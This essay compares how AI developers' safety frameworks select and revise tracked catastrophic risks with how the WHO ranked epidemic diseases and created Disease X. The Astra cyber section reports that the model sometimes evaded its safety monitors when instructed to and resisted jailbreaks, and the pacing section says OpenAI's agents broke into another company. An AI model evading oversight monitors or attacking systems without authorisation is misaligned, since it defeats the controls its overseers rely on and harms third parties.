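# How AI safety frameworks choose and revise the catastrophic risks they track

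## What it means for an AI safety framework to track a risk

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of advanced AI models states which severe risks it monitors, what level of capability will prompt it to act, and what it will then do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each framework centres on a short list of such risks.

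Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the lists of risks in twelve frameworks. Meta and the Emirati company G42 each list two kinds of risk, OpenAI and Amazon each list three, and Google DeepMind lists five. Biological weapons and cyberattack are on nearly all of the lists. Large-scale manipulation and unlawful discrimination are each on two.

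### From category to safeguard

A company that tracks a category of risk, such as cybersecurity, commits to setting thresholds for it and running regular evaluations. Its staff first write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm. They use the threat model to set a threshold, which describes the level of capability at which the company must act. The company then runs evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to see how close it is to the threshold. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must have safeguards in place before release, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and protection of the model's files against theft.

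Most developers define their thresholds by capability, as a compromise between what is easy to check and what matters most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared the possible kinds of threshold in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but some small models may be dangerous and some large ones harmless. A limit on risk itself, stated as the probability of a given amount of harm, would come closest to what matters. Aviation regulators use such limits, but AI has no comparable accident record from which to estimate the probabilities. Capability thresholds have a weakness too, because the same capability can do more or less harm depending on how people use the system after release.

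Cyberattack illustrates the whole chain, because one model went through every step of it in 2026. In OpenAI's threat model, the skilled work that attacks require is a bottleneck. A model that did this work could multiply attacks, and defenders might not keep up. OpenAI based two thresholds on this reasoning. A model reaches "High" if it removes such bottlenecks, for instance by running a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

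OpenAI's best score in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the player must break into a prepared system, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began to plan as though every new model might reach the High level, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development.

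OpenAI published the evidence three weeks later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Generalising from these results to "many" critical systems takes some judgement. OpenAI's rules allow this because they base the decision on the evidence as a whole, including test scores.

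The safeguards had to cover both attackers who use the model and attacks the model makes without authorisation. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The company also set up monitors to check the model's reasoning and actions and to stop suspicious activity, and at first it planned to open the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release reports that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to. OpenAI found that Astra behaved better than its predecessor without such instructions, but its ability to evade the monitors weakens one of the safeguards on which the release depended.

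### What listing changes, and why lists are short

For each tracked category, OpenAI tests every model its framework covers before deployment. The routine tests are automated. If they leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", which may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. Testers are supposed to extract as much from the model as a determined adversary could, which may require a separate version that almost never refuses. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the threat models and reviews a report on the model's capabilities. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on its safeguards. Company leaders then decide how to proceed, with oversight from a board committee. A model at the High level may not be deployed until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level,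 this requirement also applies during development.

OpenAI also keeps a second list, called research categories, of risks that it studies but does not yet give full thresholds and safeguards. It promises to develop threat models and tests for these risks, and to publish summaries where feasible. Moving a risk from one list to the other therefore changes what the company must do before a release, even if nobody's opinion of the danger has changed.

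It became clear in August 2026 how much crossing a threshold can burden a developer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. OpenAI took these steps only partly because its framework listed cyberattack as a risk. It was also responding to a break-in that its own agents had carried out at another company, Hugging Face, in July. The 2025 framework called for a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified matching safeguards, but in practice the company paused the work that fell short of its new security rules and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls.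 In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run of this kind.

No developer could do all this for every harm that AI might cause, and most do not try. They handle the broad run of problems through ordinary policies and keep the framework as an extra layer for a few. The industry's own account of which few is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published in June of that year. It gives four features that make a risk suitable:

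- Heightened marginal risk. The model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.
- Severity and scale. The harm could reach many people, or cost tens of billions of dollars.
- Credibility. Someone can describe a believable path to extreme harm. The path may be an unlikely one, though the Forum warns developers against becoming too speculative.
- Velocity and irreversibility. The harm could arrive at once or be impossible to undo, with too little warning for a developer to react.

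The fourth feature best explains why these risks get a framework. If a harm builds slowly and people can reverse it, a company can watch for it and respond. This feature also excludes slow, cumulative harms, however large they grow.

The first feature depends on a baseline, and choosing one is difficult. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, in its initial assessments, with those available in 2023. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon ask what a model adds to the tools available now. A fixed baseline may put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little risk and the total grows without any single release counting as a large step. It could even lead a developer to stop tracking a risk because several companies had already released equally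 dangerous models.

The Forum writes that frameworks are "especially valuable" for risks that share its four features, and it suggests using the features to analyse newly discovered risks. It does not say that a risk must have all four to be listed. Because the Forum is describing its own members' practice, its agreement with their lists is not an independent check on them. Its publications do show a change in the risks covered. In an earlier brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Forum named only two domains, cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and saw no broad consensus on any other. By June 2025 it had added advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a model that pursues its own aims or automates AI research, though it acknowledged that there was no established way to assess this.

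### Two ways to get a list wrong

In conventional risk management, an organisation chooses its scope and criteria before it identifies or measures any risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this choice determines which impacts get emphasis, whom the organisation consults and how much risk it will accept. A mistake at this stage affects every later step.

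One mistake is to leave out a risk that matters. Nobody then writes a threat model or builds tests for it, so no test result can trigger a safeguard. The main loss is time to prepare. OpenAI wrote its Critical cyber threshold sixteen months before it judged that a model had met it, and it still had to delay parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections. Preparation for an unlisted risk starts when someone notices the danger, which may be after the harm has happened.

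A framework can also err by listing a risk that does not matter. The company then spends money and expert time on tests and gives less attention to worse dangers. If a model crosses the threshold for that risk, the safeguards affect users too. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. There was good evidence for listing that risk, but safeguards for a mistakenly listed one could disrupt as much work without protecting anyone.

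A rough inequality helps to compare the two. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss it would cause, and *r* the share of that loss that listing would prevent. Let *E* be the cost of running evaluations, *q* the chance that the results trigger safeguards, and *S* the cost of those safeguards and the delay. Listing is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *E* + *q* × *S*.

Nobody can fill in these numbers with confidence, but the form of the inequality is still informative. A company pays the large cost, *S*, only if a model crosses the threshold, so a mistaken listing may cost little more than its tests. The Forum argues similarly for "if-then" thresholds, which let a company avoid both spending on safeguards too early and adding them too late. But this requires good tests, because *q* includes false alarms. OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold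 only because it could not rule that out. A risk with poor tests could trigger safeguards repeatedly.

The developer bears most of the burden of tracking a risk, and can see it in its budget and release dates. If a developer leaves out a risk it should have tracked, most of the harm would fall on the public, and it would stay invisible until something happened. A company that considered only the effects on itself would therefore keep its list too short.

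### Three designs of list

If a framework uses a closed list, its duties apply only to the risks on that list until someone revises it. OpenAI's three tracked categories work this way. Testing is straightforward because everyone knows what to test for, but the list gives no protection against a danger its drafters missed.

A second design adds a placeholder category for a threat not yet identified. The best-known example is "Disease X", the World Health Organization's placeholder for an unknown disease. In the first version of its framework, in December 2023, OpenAI came close to this by promising to keep looking for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk". With a placeholder, someone can be made responsible for the search and given a budget, but nobody can set a threshold because it isn't yet known what to measure.

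The remaining design uses a general clause, which covers any risk that meets a definition of harm, whether or not the framework lists it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, combines such a clause with a list. The clause covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The list names the four categories that OpenAI currently addresses under that definition: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. With a general clause, a company can't justify ignoring a danger by saying it wasn't on the list. But someone must still find the danger, and the tiers OpenAI uses to grade a model's capabilities exist only for the named categories.

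### Gravity, measurement and the right tool

Whether a risk is grave is a separate question from whether a developer can measure it and whether a threshold is the right tool against it. In the inequality above, *L* is how grave the risk is. Poor measurement adds false alarms to *q* and lowers *r*. Using a threshold where it is the wrong tool also lowers *r*, however good the tests are. A framework can therefore leave out a grave risk because the developer can't measure it well or because a threshold is the wrong tool against it.

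Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a severe risk that a developer has chosen not to track. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to its research categories in 2025, without arguing that the harm from a nuclear explosion would be minor. It said that the knowledge needed for a working weapon is largely classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that no one can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. It continued to train its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Developers can still track a risk that is difficult to measure. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept nuclear weapons on their lists as part of CBRN in the versions of their frameworks that METR surveyed.

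Persuasion is harder to classify. When OpenAI left it off the tracked list in 2025, it gave two reasons: many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and persuasion does not fit criteria tied to the company's definition of severe harm. The first reason concerns the right remedy and the second largely concerns severity, so someone could accept either without the other. By 2026 harmful manipulation was one of the four categories in OpenAI's legal framework, but it had no capability tiers. OpenAI's view was that many of these risks, including influence campaigns, are best handled by monitoring how people use a model after release. Google DeepMind also lists harmful manipulation, but its framework is built around capability thresholds. The two companies may well agree about how much damage manipulation could do and differ only over whether testing a model before release would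 help prevent it.

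## How the WHO ranked epidemic threats in 2017

The World Health Organization (WHO) faces a similar choice about which diseases to prioritise, and for its 2017 ranking it published its criteria, some of the scores and an account of the arguments. In 2015, its member states asked for a plan to speed up the development of tests, vaccines and treatments during epidemics. The plan, called the R&D Blueprint, centres on a short list of severe emerging diseases that could cause a public health emergency and for which few or no countermeasures exist. It excludes influenza, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS, regardless of how many people they kill, because they already have large programmes. While drafting the Blueprint, the WHO aimed for a list of five to ten pathogens.

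Listing a disease commits WHO to further work, as listing a risk in an AI framework commits the developer. For each priority disease, WHO draws up a research roadmap, specifies the vaccines, treatments and tests it wants, and prepares generic protocols for clinical trials.

In December 2015, experts agreed on a first list that named eight diseases as the most urgent. According to Infection Control Today's *WHO Issues List of Top Emerging Diseases Likely to Cause Major Epidemics*, they put three more in a second tier: chikungunya, Zika, and severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome (SFTS), a viral disease spread by ticks. WHO regarded this list as a stopgap. *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains that WHO wanted a procedure it could repeat as new vaccines arrived and new threats appeared. WHO also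 had to answer a 2015 review by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, which found that WHO's earlier disease rankings gave too little detail, did not make clear where their criteria came from, and lacked outside review. Most of the paper's authors worked at WHO, so their favourable verdict on the new method is not independent, though they acknowledge several of its faults.

WHO spent about a year developing the method. One group of experts proposed criteria in 2015, another revised and weighted them in November 2016, and a committee of 24 met in Geneva in January 2017 to assess the diseases. Because WHO had set the weights beforehand, committee members could not adjust them to raise the ranking of a disease they favoured.

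### Cutting the long list

WHO first used the Delphi method to cut the candidates to a number that the committee could compare in detail. In this method, experts answer a question separately and usually anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Before the meeting, each member could propose up to two diseases. Members agreed to send every disease on the 2015 list straight to the detailed comparison, because those diseases had never been assessed with the new method. They scored ten others on a scale from 0 (no epidemic potential, or effective countermeasures already easy to get) to 1,000 (notable epidemic potential and no countermeasures available or in development). They then heard a briefing of two or three minutes on each disease, discussed it openly, and scored again.

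WHO's *2017 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2017) gives both sets of results:

| Disease | Mean score, before and after discussion | Experts scoring it above 500, before and after | Short-listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFTS | 505 → 656 | 63% → 67% | Yes |
| South American haemorrhagic fevers | 487 → 528 | 58% → 67% | Yes |
| Plague | 361 → 489 | 26% → 44% | Yes |
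| Mayaro | 443 → 461 | 37% → 22% | No |
| Yellow fever | 423 → 394 | 42% → 44% | No |
| Chandipura | 350 → 350 | 11% → 33% | No |
| Usutu | 387 → 344 | 32% → 22% | No |
| Kyasanur Forest disease | 408 → 300 | 32% → 11% | No |
| Oropouche | 376 → 283 | 32% → 11% | No |
| Dengue | 361 → 267 | 32% → 11% | No |

WHO attributes the changes to the discussion, but fewer experts may have scored in the second round. Every percentage from the first round is a whole number of nineteenths, and every percentage from the second is a whole number of ninths. So about 19 of the 24 experts probably scored the first time and perhaps only nine the second, although 18 would also fit. If only nine did, some of the changes may be due to which experts were still scoring.

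The committee used the scores to guide its discussion and did not apply a cut-off. It set aside yellow fever and dengue because each already had a large international programme, even though yellow fever had as many high scores as plague in the second round. It set aside seven other diseases, including two that members proposed during the meeting, because it knew too little about them to judge the threat. WHO recommended basic research on these seven, but excluding diseases for this reason makes it harder for the least understood ones to get onto a list meant to encourage research. AI developers have the same difficulty with risks they cannot yet measure.

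Hantaviral diseases, another late proposal, joined the short list without a triage score. Chikungunya dropped out, although it had been in the second tier in 2015 and several experts stressed its dangers. WHO's report gives no reason specific to chikungunya. Si Mehand and colleagues count 18 candidates, the eight most urgent diseases from 2015 and ten others, while the meeting report names 20 because it includes Zika and chikungunya.

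Thirteen diseases went forward to the detailed comparison. They were the original eight, Zika, SFTS, South American haemorrhagic fevers, plague and hantaviral diseases.

### Eight criteria and 39 statements

The committee compared the thirteen diseases on eight criteria, which WHO had broken down into 39 statements. An appendix to *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* lists all 39 statements, including "there is widespread human to human transmission" and "the disease can cause major fear".

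| Criterion | Place in the 2017 order | Statements in 2017 | Weight in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-to-human transmission | 1 | 7 | 23.87% |
| Lack of medical countermeasures | 2 | 8 | none (used for screening) |
| Severity, or share of patients who die | 3 | 2 | 16.25% |
| Contact between humans and animals | 4 (tied) | 7 | 9.16% |
| Other factors, such as a changing geographic range or possible use as a weapon | 4 (tied) | 5 | 11.51% |
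| Public health conditions in the affected area | 6 | 2 | 13.78% |
| Effects on society | 7 | 5 | 12.85% |
| Potential of the pathogen to evolve | 8 | 3 | 12.58% |

The 2017 order, with its tie for fourth place, appears to follow the weights that experts set in November 2016. The percentages come from the next annual review, when a wider group reweighted the seven remaining criteria in an online survey. Contact with animals fell from joint fourth to last, and public health conditions rose from sixth to third. The two groups answered nearly the same question just over a year apart, so the weights depend a good deal on whom WHO asked.

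There is no standard number of criteria either. *Scoping review on the prioritisation of high-consequence infectious pathogens* compares exercises including one that used two criteria, one that used twelve, and seven, run with help from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that used five each. *Strengthening India's pandemic preparedness with the four zonal institutes of virology* describes a scoring tool, based partly on WHO's method, that also uses five. Its designers gave the most weight, 25%, to outbreak potential, close to the weight WHO's experts gave human transmission in 2018.

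WHO divided the weight of each criterion equally among its statements. A statement about high mortality carried half the weight of the severity criterion, while one about widespread transmission carried only a seventh of the weight of the transmission criterion. The statement about whether there was any evidence of transmission between people counted as much as the one about widespread transmission, so diseases that could pass between people but rarely did ranked higher than the experts expected. Some members at the meeting wanted to make high transmission a separate criterion with a heavy weight, and others strongly opposed this. WHO left the question for its next review of the method.

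### How the analytic hierarchy process works

WHO combined these judgements using Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. This is a form of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods that score options on several criteria, weight the criteria and combine the scores. Saaty's method derives the weights and scores by comparing criteria or options two at a time. An expert who would struggle to give transmission a weight out of 100 may still be able to judge that it matters three times as much as another criterion.

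Suppose an expert weighing three criteria considers A three times as important as B, A five times as important as C, and B twice as important as C. These answers go into a table in which each entry gives the importance of the row's criterion relative to the column's. Each entry below the diagonal is the reciprocal of the matching entry above it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
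| **B** | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| **C** | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

One way to turn the table into weights is to take the geometric mean of each row. With three entries, this means multiplying them together and taking the cube root:

- A: ∛(1 × 3 × 5) = 2.47
- B: ∛(1/3 × 1 × 2) = 0.87
- C: ∛(1/5 × 1/2 × 1) = 0.46

These add up to 3.80, and dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. WHO's program instead divided each entry by its column total and then averaged across each row. In this example, both methods give the same weights to two decimal places.

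The expert's answers are slightly inconsistent. If A is three times as important as B, and B is twice as important as C, then A should be six times as important as C, but the expert said five. Saaty devised a consistency ratio that compares such mismatches with those that random answers would produce. Judgements with a ratio above 10% are too inconsistent to use, but the ratio here is about 0.3%.

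WHO combined the answers of several experts by taking their geometric mean. An ordinary average can give contradictory results. Suppose one expert says that A is four times as important as B, and another says that B is four times as important as A. The ordinary average of 4 and 1/4 is 2.125 whether we compare A to B or B to A, so each would be about twice as important as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, so A and B are rated equally important.

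WHO used full pairwise comparison only to weight the criteria. For the diseases, experts placed all thirteen on a slider from 0 to 10 for each statement, and the program turned the gaps into ratios by adding one. A gap of two points therefore meant "three times as much", whether the scores were 3 and 5 or 7 and 9. From these ratios the program worked out each disease's share of every statement, in the same way as the weights above. It then multiplied each share by the weight of the statement and added up the results:

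total for a disease = sum over all statements of (weight of statement × disease's share on it).

WHO chose a relative scale because there are no accepted standards for scoring emerging diseases in absolute terms. The shares on each statement add up to 1, even if the experts are comparing thirteen mild diseases. The totals therefore show which candidates the experts rated highest, but not whether any of them is dangerous enough to list. Anyone who ranked AI risks this way would still have to decide separately how dangerous a risk must be to make the list.

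If nobody on the committee could score a disease on a particular statement, the program treated that disease as equal to the others. This moved the disease towards the middle of the ranking on that statement.

### From overlapping scores to a list

WHO measured how much the experts disagreed and used this to calculate a range for each disease's total. The ranges overlapped for many diseases, so the committee could not rank them from the totals alone. The committee also had reason to be cautious because some members had read the same statement in different ways, and others had such trouble with the online survey that they gave WHO their answers by hand.

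The committee used the totals to sort the diseases into groups. According to WHO's meeting report, five went directly onto the priority list: Ebola, Marburg, Zika, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Si Mehand and colleagues include a sixth, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, but they also write that eight diseases were still undecided, which fits the meeting report's count of five.

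The paper calls the last stage another Delphi round, but in the meeting report it reads as an open discussion in which members could ask questions and argue for or against each remaining disease. After much debate, they dropped plague because several countermeasures existed and more were in the later stages of development. They also dropped hantaviral diseases because they thought the risk was smaller.

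Members then agreed to combine diseases into one entry only if the diseases were similar and came from closely related pathogens, so that a common countermeasure might be possible. They therefore grouped Ebola with Marburg, and Lassa fever with the South American haemorrhagic fevers. Grouping also let the list cover some diseases that nobody had assessed. The committee widened the Nipah entry to include related viruses that could cause epidemics. SARS was effectively eradicated, so the committee made it an example within a broader entry for highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases other than MERS, partly because new coronaviruses might emerge.

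The final list had nine entries, in no order of priority:

- arenaviral haemorrhagic fevers, including Lassa fever
- Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever
- filoviral diseases, including Ebola and Marburg
- MERS
- other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases, such as SARS
- Nipah and related henipaviral diseases
- Rift Valley fever
- SFTS
- Zika

The committee dropped the two tiers used in 2015 because it felt they complicated the message about how much research was needed. A year later, the next committee brought back something similar by recommending research on several diseases it left off the list. Several people who attended both meetings thought SFTS and chikungunya would probably have gone into such a category in 2017 if one had existed. OpenAI's research categories serve much the same purpose.

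### What changed when the weights changed

WHO then ran a sensitivity analysis, changing the criteria's weights to see whether the ranking would hold. When analysts weighted all the criteria equally, following a similar exercise in Kenya, Lassa fever and Rift Valley fever swapped places, but the ranking otherwise stayed largely the same. Raising each weight by 20% had no notable effect. Removing a heavily weighted criterion, such as human transmission, changed the scores a great deal but the order much less. Doubling the heavy weights had a similar result. The diseases stayed in the same three groups in every test.

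Si Mehand and colleagues were surprised that the countermeasures criterion had a high weight, yet removing it or doubling its weight made almost no difference to the ranking. They suggest that this was because the Blueprint considers only diseases with few or no countermeasures, so the candidates all scored about the same. This would explain the result, because if thirteen diseases score equally on a criterion, each receives one-thirteenth of its weight, and changing the weight cannot move one disease past another. Plague was an exception, since it had countermeasures, but it was already in the bottom group.

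A criterion can therefore make up a large part of every score without affecting how the candidates rank. *Prioritisation of infectious diseases from a public health perspective*, a French ranking of 94 infectious entities in 2024, reports how much each criterion contributed to the scores. Among 14 high-priority entities, the share of patients who die contributed the most, at 17.7%, but that percentage does not measure how much the criterion affected the ranking.

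WHO responded by turning countermeasures into a screen, a test that a disease must pass before anyone scores it. *The WHO R&D Blueprint* (Si Mehand, Al-Shorbaji and colleagues, 2018) describes the change in its account of that year's review. In a weighted total, a disease with a good vaccine can still rank high if it is deadly or spreads fast, whereas a screen excludes it. The screen is the better choice for a list of diseases that lack countermeasures, but somebody still has to decide which diseases pass. Plague reached the short list again in 2018, and the committee removed it in a closed ballot by a majority of more than two-thirds. It removed West Nile virus disease by a simple majority.

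The analysts also ran the 2017 data through SMART Vaccines, a different ranking tool that uses absolute values, and got the same three groups. This is good evidence that the groups did not depend on the analytic hierarchy process. It is weaker evidence that the experts were right, because both tools used the same experts' scores. Changing the weights has the same limitation. If the committee had overrated Ebola on most of the statements, Ebola would have ranked near the top in every test.

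### Who could nominate, and what they remembered

During the meeting, members noticed that the diseases with the most support had all caused major outbreaks recently. They worried about recall bias, the tendency to rate recent or memorable dangers as more important than others, and pointed to Ebola's high scores on several criteria. Zika is an even clearer case. Experts put it in the second tier in December 2015, but thirteen months later, after a large epidemic, it was in the top group.

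However, a recent outbreak is also evidence that a disease can spread widely and that medicine was not ready for it, and a committee would also be wrong to ignore that. We cannot tell from the rankings how much of Zika's rise came from what experts had learned and how much from its being on their minds. A bias toward recent outbreaks would do the most harm by drawing attention away from diseases that have not yet caused a large one, where early research could help most.

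WHO's main remedy for recall bias was a "landscape review", an assessment of the evidence on every candidate disease, made independently of recent events. It planned to commission reviews in future years but could not do so for 2017, because it finished key parts of the method less than two weeks before the meeting. Si Mehand and colleagues also proposed briefing experts about recall bias before they scored the diseases, and perhaps developing a statistical correction for recent emergencies. For 2018, WHO compiled a background document on each short-listed disease.

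The other acknowledged weakness is that few people could nominate diseases. The new candidates came from the 2015 meeting and the committee, and careful scoring could not make up for leaving out a disease that none of them had thought of. Other researchers have searched more widely. Cox and colleagues, for example, started with more than 3,000 infectious organisms in North America and narrowed them to 651 relevant to their study.

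Between August and December 2017, WHO asked more than 90 experts, including people its regional offices had chosen, to nominate diseases for the 2018 review. They produced a long list of 20 additions, from anthrax to West Nile virus disease, and six reached the short list. The committee ruled four of those outside the Blueprint's scope, and the other two, chikungunya and emerging non-polio enteroviruses, scored low. None of the six made the final list. The smaller group may have missed little. But the same experts also chose which nominations to take forward, each picking up to five. This favours diseases that many of them already know, so a danger that only one specialist understands could be nominated and still have little chance of reaching the committee.

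### A new disease between reviews

WHO planned to review the list every year and the method every two years. For cases that could not wait, it created a "decision instrument", a decision tree for unknown diseases and known ones that start to behave unusually. According to an appendix to *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases*, users consider the available information, then decide whether the disease warrants an emergency review and whether to consider it at the next annual review. The instrument uses the same criteria as the annual review, and WHO could recall some or all of the committee for an emergency review. By the 2018 review, no disease had been added to the list this way.

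The instrument can speed up the listing of a disease only after somebody has noticed it. To prepare for threats that nobody had noticed, the 2017 committee encouraged research that would help against many diseases, such as tools for identifying the cause of a syndrome and countermeasures that work on several pathogens. It also added a line beside the nine entries to cover any disease that the instrument might identify. WHO renamed that line Disease X in 2018. In *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), it reorganised its assessment around families of pathogens.

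## Disease X and the change from named diseases to virus families

Disease X began as a procedural entry that WHO added to its list in March 2017. The entry covered only "any disease identified by the Blueprint's decision instrument for new diseases", so work under it would start only once a disease had been identified through the instrument.

In February 2018, the review committee made the line a separate entry, beside seven entries for known diseases. The meeting report, WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018), mentions no debate about this change. The committee did not score Disease X, and could hardly have done so, because nobody can say how an unidentified disease spreads or how often it kills.

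WHO first explained Disease X as the possibility that a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease could start a serious international epidemic (Healio, *WHO prioritizes 'Disease X' in R&D blueprint*, 2018). Later that year, a paper by Si Mehand and colleagues added the possibility that a known pathogen might change, for example by spreading more easily or causing worse illness. This made the entry much wider, since many familiar viruses could change in this way.

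WHO hoped the Disease X entry would encourage work that did not depend on knowing the pathogen. The aim was to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that scientists could adapt quickly to many different outbreaks (Gale, 2024). Such an adaptable system is called a platform. A vaccine maker keeps the same basic components and inserts a new genetic or protein sequence for each pathogen. It can set up production in advance, and regulators who already know the platform may allow trials of the next vaccine sooner. In *Pathogens prioritization*, WHO also recommends standard trial designs that regulators and ethics committees approve before an outbreak.

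The same committee narrowed the rest of the list. Members preferred to name specific diseases, so the two coronavirus entries of 2017, one of which left room for new viruses, became "MERS and SARS". Other dangerous coronaviruses went into a group that WHO said researchers should watch carefully and the committee should reconsider the next year. A new coronavirus disease such as COVID-19, which appeared less than two years after the 2018 list, would have fitted a named entry in 2017 but could count only as Disease X in 2018.

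### What helped against COVID-19

Much of the evidence comes from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations launched in January 2017 to pay for vaccines against future epidemics. CEPI funded work on both named diseases and Disease X, so its spending allows a rough comparison of the two. By October 2019, it had committed more than $456 million (CEPI, 2019). Up to $54 million of this, about 12%, was for three platforms intended for unknown diseases. CEPI was also funding 19 candidate vaccines against five named diseases, including five against MERS.

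The MERS work soon proved useful against COVID-19. According to Mooney's *Preparing for the next "Disease X"*, CEPI began work on COVID-19 vaccines within two weeks of the publication of the virus's genome, when there were 141 confirmed cases worldwide. It had already invested over $140 million in MERS vaccines, and most of its partners in that work switched to the new virus within a few weeks. Sarah Gilbert, who helped create the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine, likewise told Oxford's Pandemic Sciences Institute that years of MERS research had given her team a head start. CEPI and Oxford both benefit when funders believe this, but it is hard to explain how so many partners switched so quickly unless the earlier work was useful.

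WHO's list was only one reason for the MERS work. CEPI's first call for proposals covered MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah, all of which WHO had listed, but CEPI also made its own choices. It later funded vaccines against chikungunya, which WHO had twice left off the list.

None of the three Disease X platforms produced any of the first COVID-19 vaccines to reach the public. CEPI had awarded $34 million to the German company CureVac for an mRNA "printer". Wellcome's *CEPI can develop new vaccines to fight epidemics* lists the other two awards as up to $10.6 million to the University of Queensland for a "molecular clamp" and up to $8.4 million to Imperial College London for a self-amplifying RNA system.

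General platforms also mattered. The Oxford COVID-19 vaccine used one called ChAdOx1, a modified animal virus that carries genetic material from the target pathogen into the body. CEPI had supported ChAdOx1 through a grant of up to $19 million for vaccines against MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah, which all used the platform, so money for named diseases also developed a general tool. The University of Oxford's *Oxford and Liverpool scientists launch new vaccine trial* credits the MERS research with making the COVID-19 vaccine's rapid development possible, and reports that the vaccine saved an estimated six million lives. We cannot divide that figure between the platform and the experience with a related virus, because the team used both.

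COVID-19 was also a fairly easy test of preparation for an unknown disease, because two other viruses in the same family had already caused deadly outbreaks and vaccine work on the family was under way. The response to a new virus from a family that nobody had studied closely would depend much more on the platforms.

### What the entry itself changed

Funding figures are the clearest evidence that Disease X mattered. *Keep focus on emerging infections, Disease X* (2020) reports that funding for "Disease X and other" research, including platforms and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, rose from about $14 million in 2016 to more than $171 million in 2018. That year, coronaviruses received $41 million and Ebola around $360 million.

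The figures come from Policy Cures Research, a think tank that tracks research spending. Its *Amidst COVID-19, Disease X looms and more cross-cutting R&D funds needed* (2020) attributes part of the overall growth in 2017 and 2018 to the creation of CEPI and growing recognition of Disease X as a priority. It is difficult to separate the effects of the two. CEPI asked for platform proposals in September 2017, five months before WHO put Disease X on the list as its own entry, so the 2018 entry cannot have caused that request. The obscure line from March 2017 might have influenced it. The funding category is also broad enough to include work that would have gone ahead whatever it was called.

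When CEPI funded the Imperial platform, its chief executive pointed out that WHO had listed Disease X as a priority, according to Imperial College London's *Tailor-made flu and Disease X vaccines to be created*. The listing helped CEPI explain its spending, but CEPI might have spent just as much without it. On this evidence, the listing probably added some support to a plan that already existed.

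Disease X had less effect outside vaccines. WHO's aims for it included diagnostics and drugs, but CEPI worked mainly on vaccines, and Policy Cures Research found that other products had fallen behind. Between 2014 and 2018, vaccines received just over half of all research funding for emerging diseases, while drugs received 6.7% and diagnostics 3.6%.

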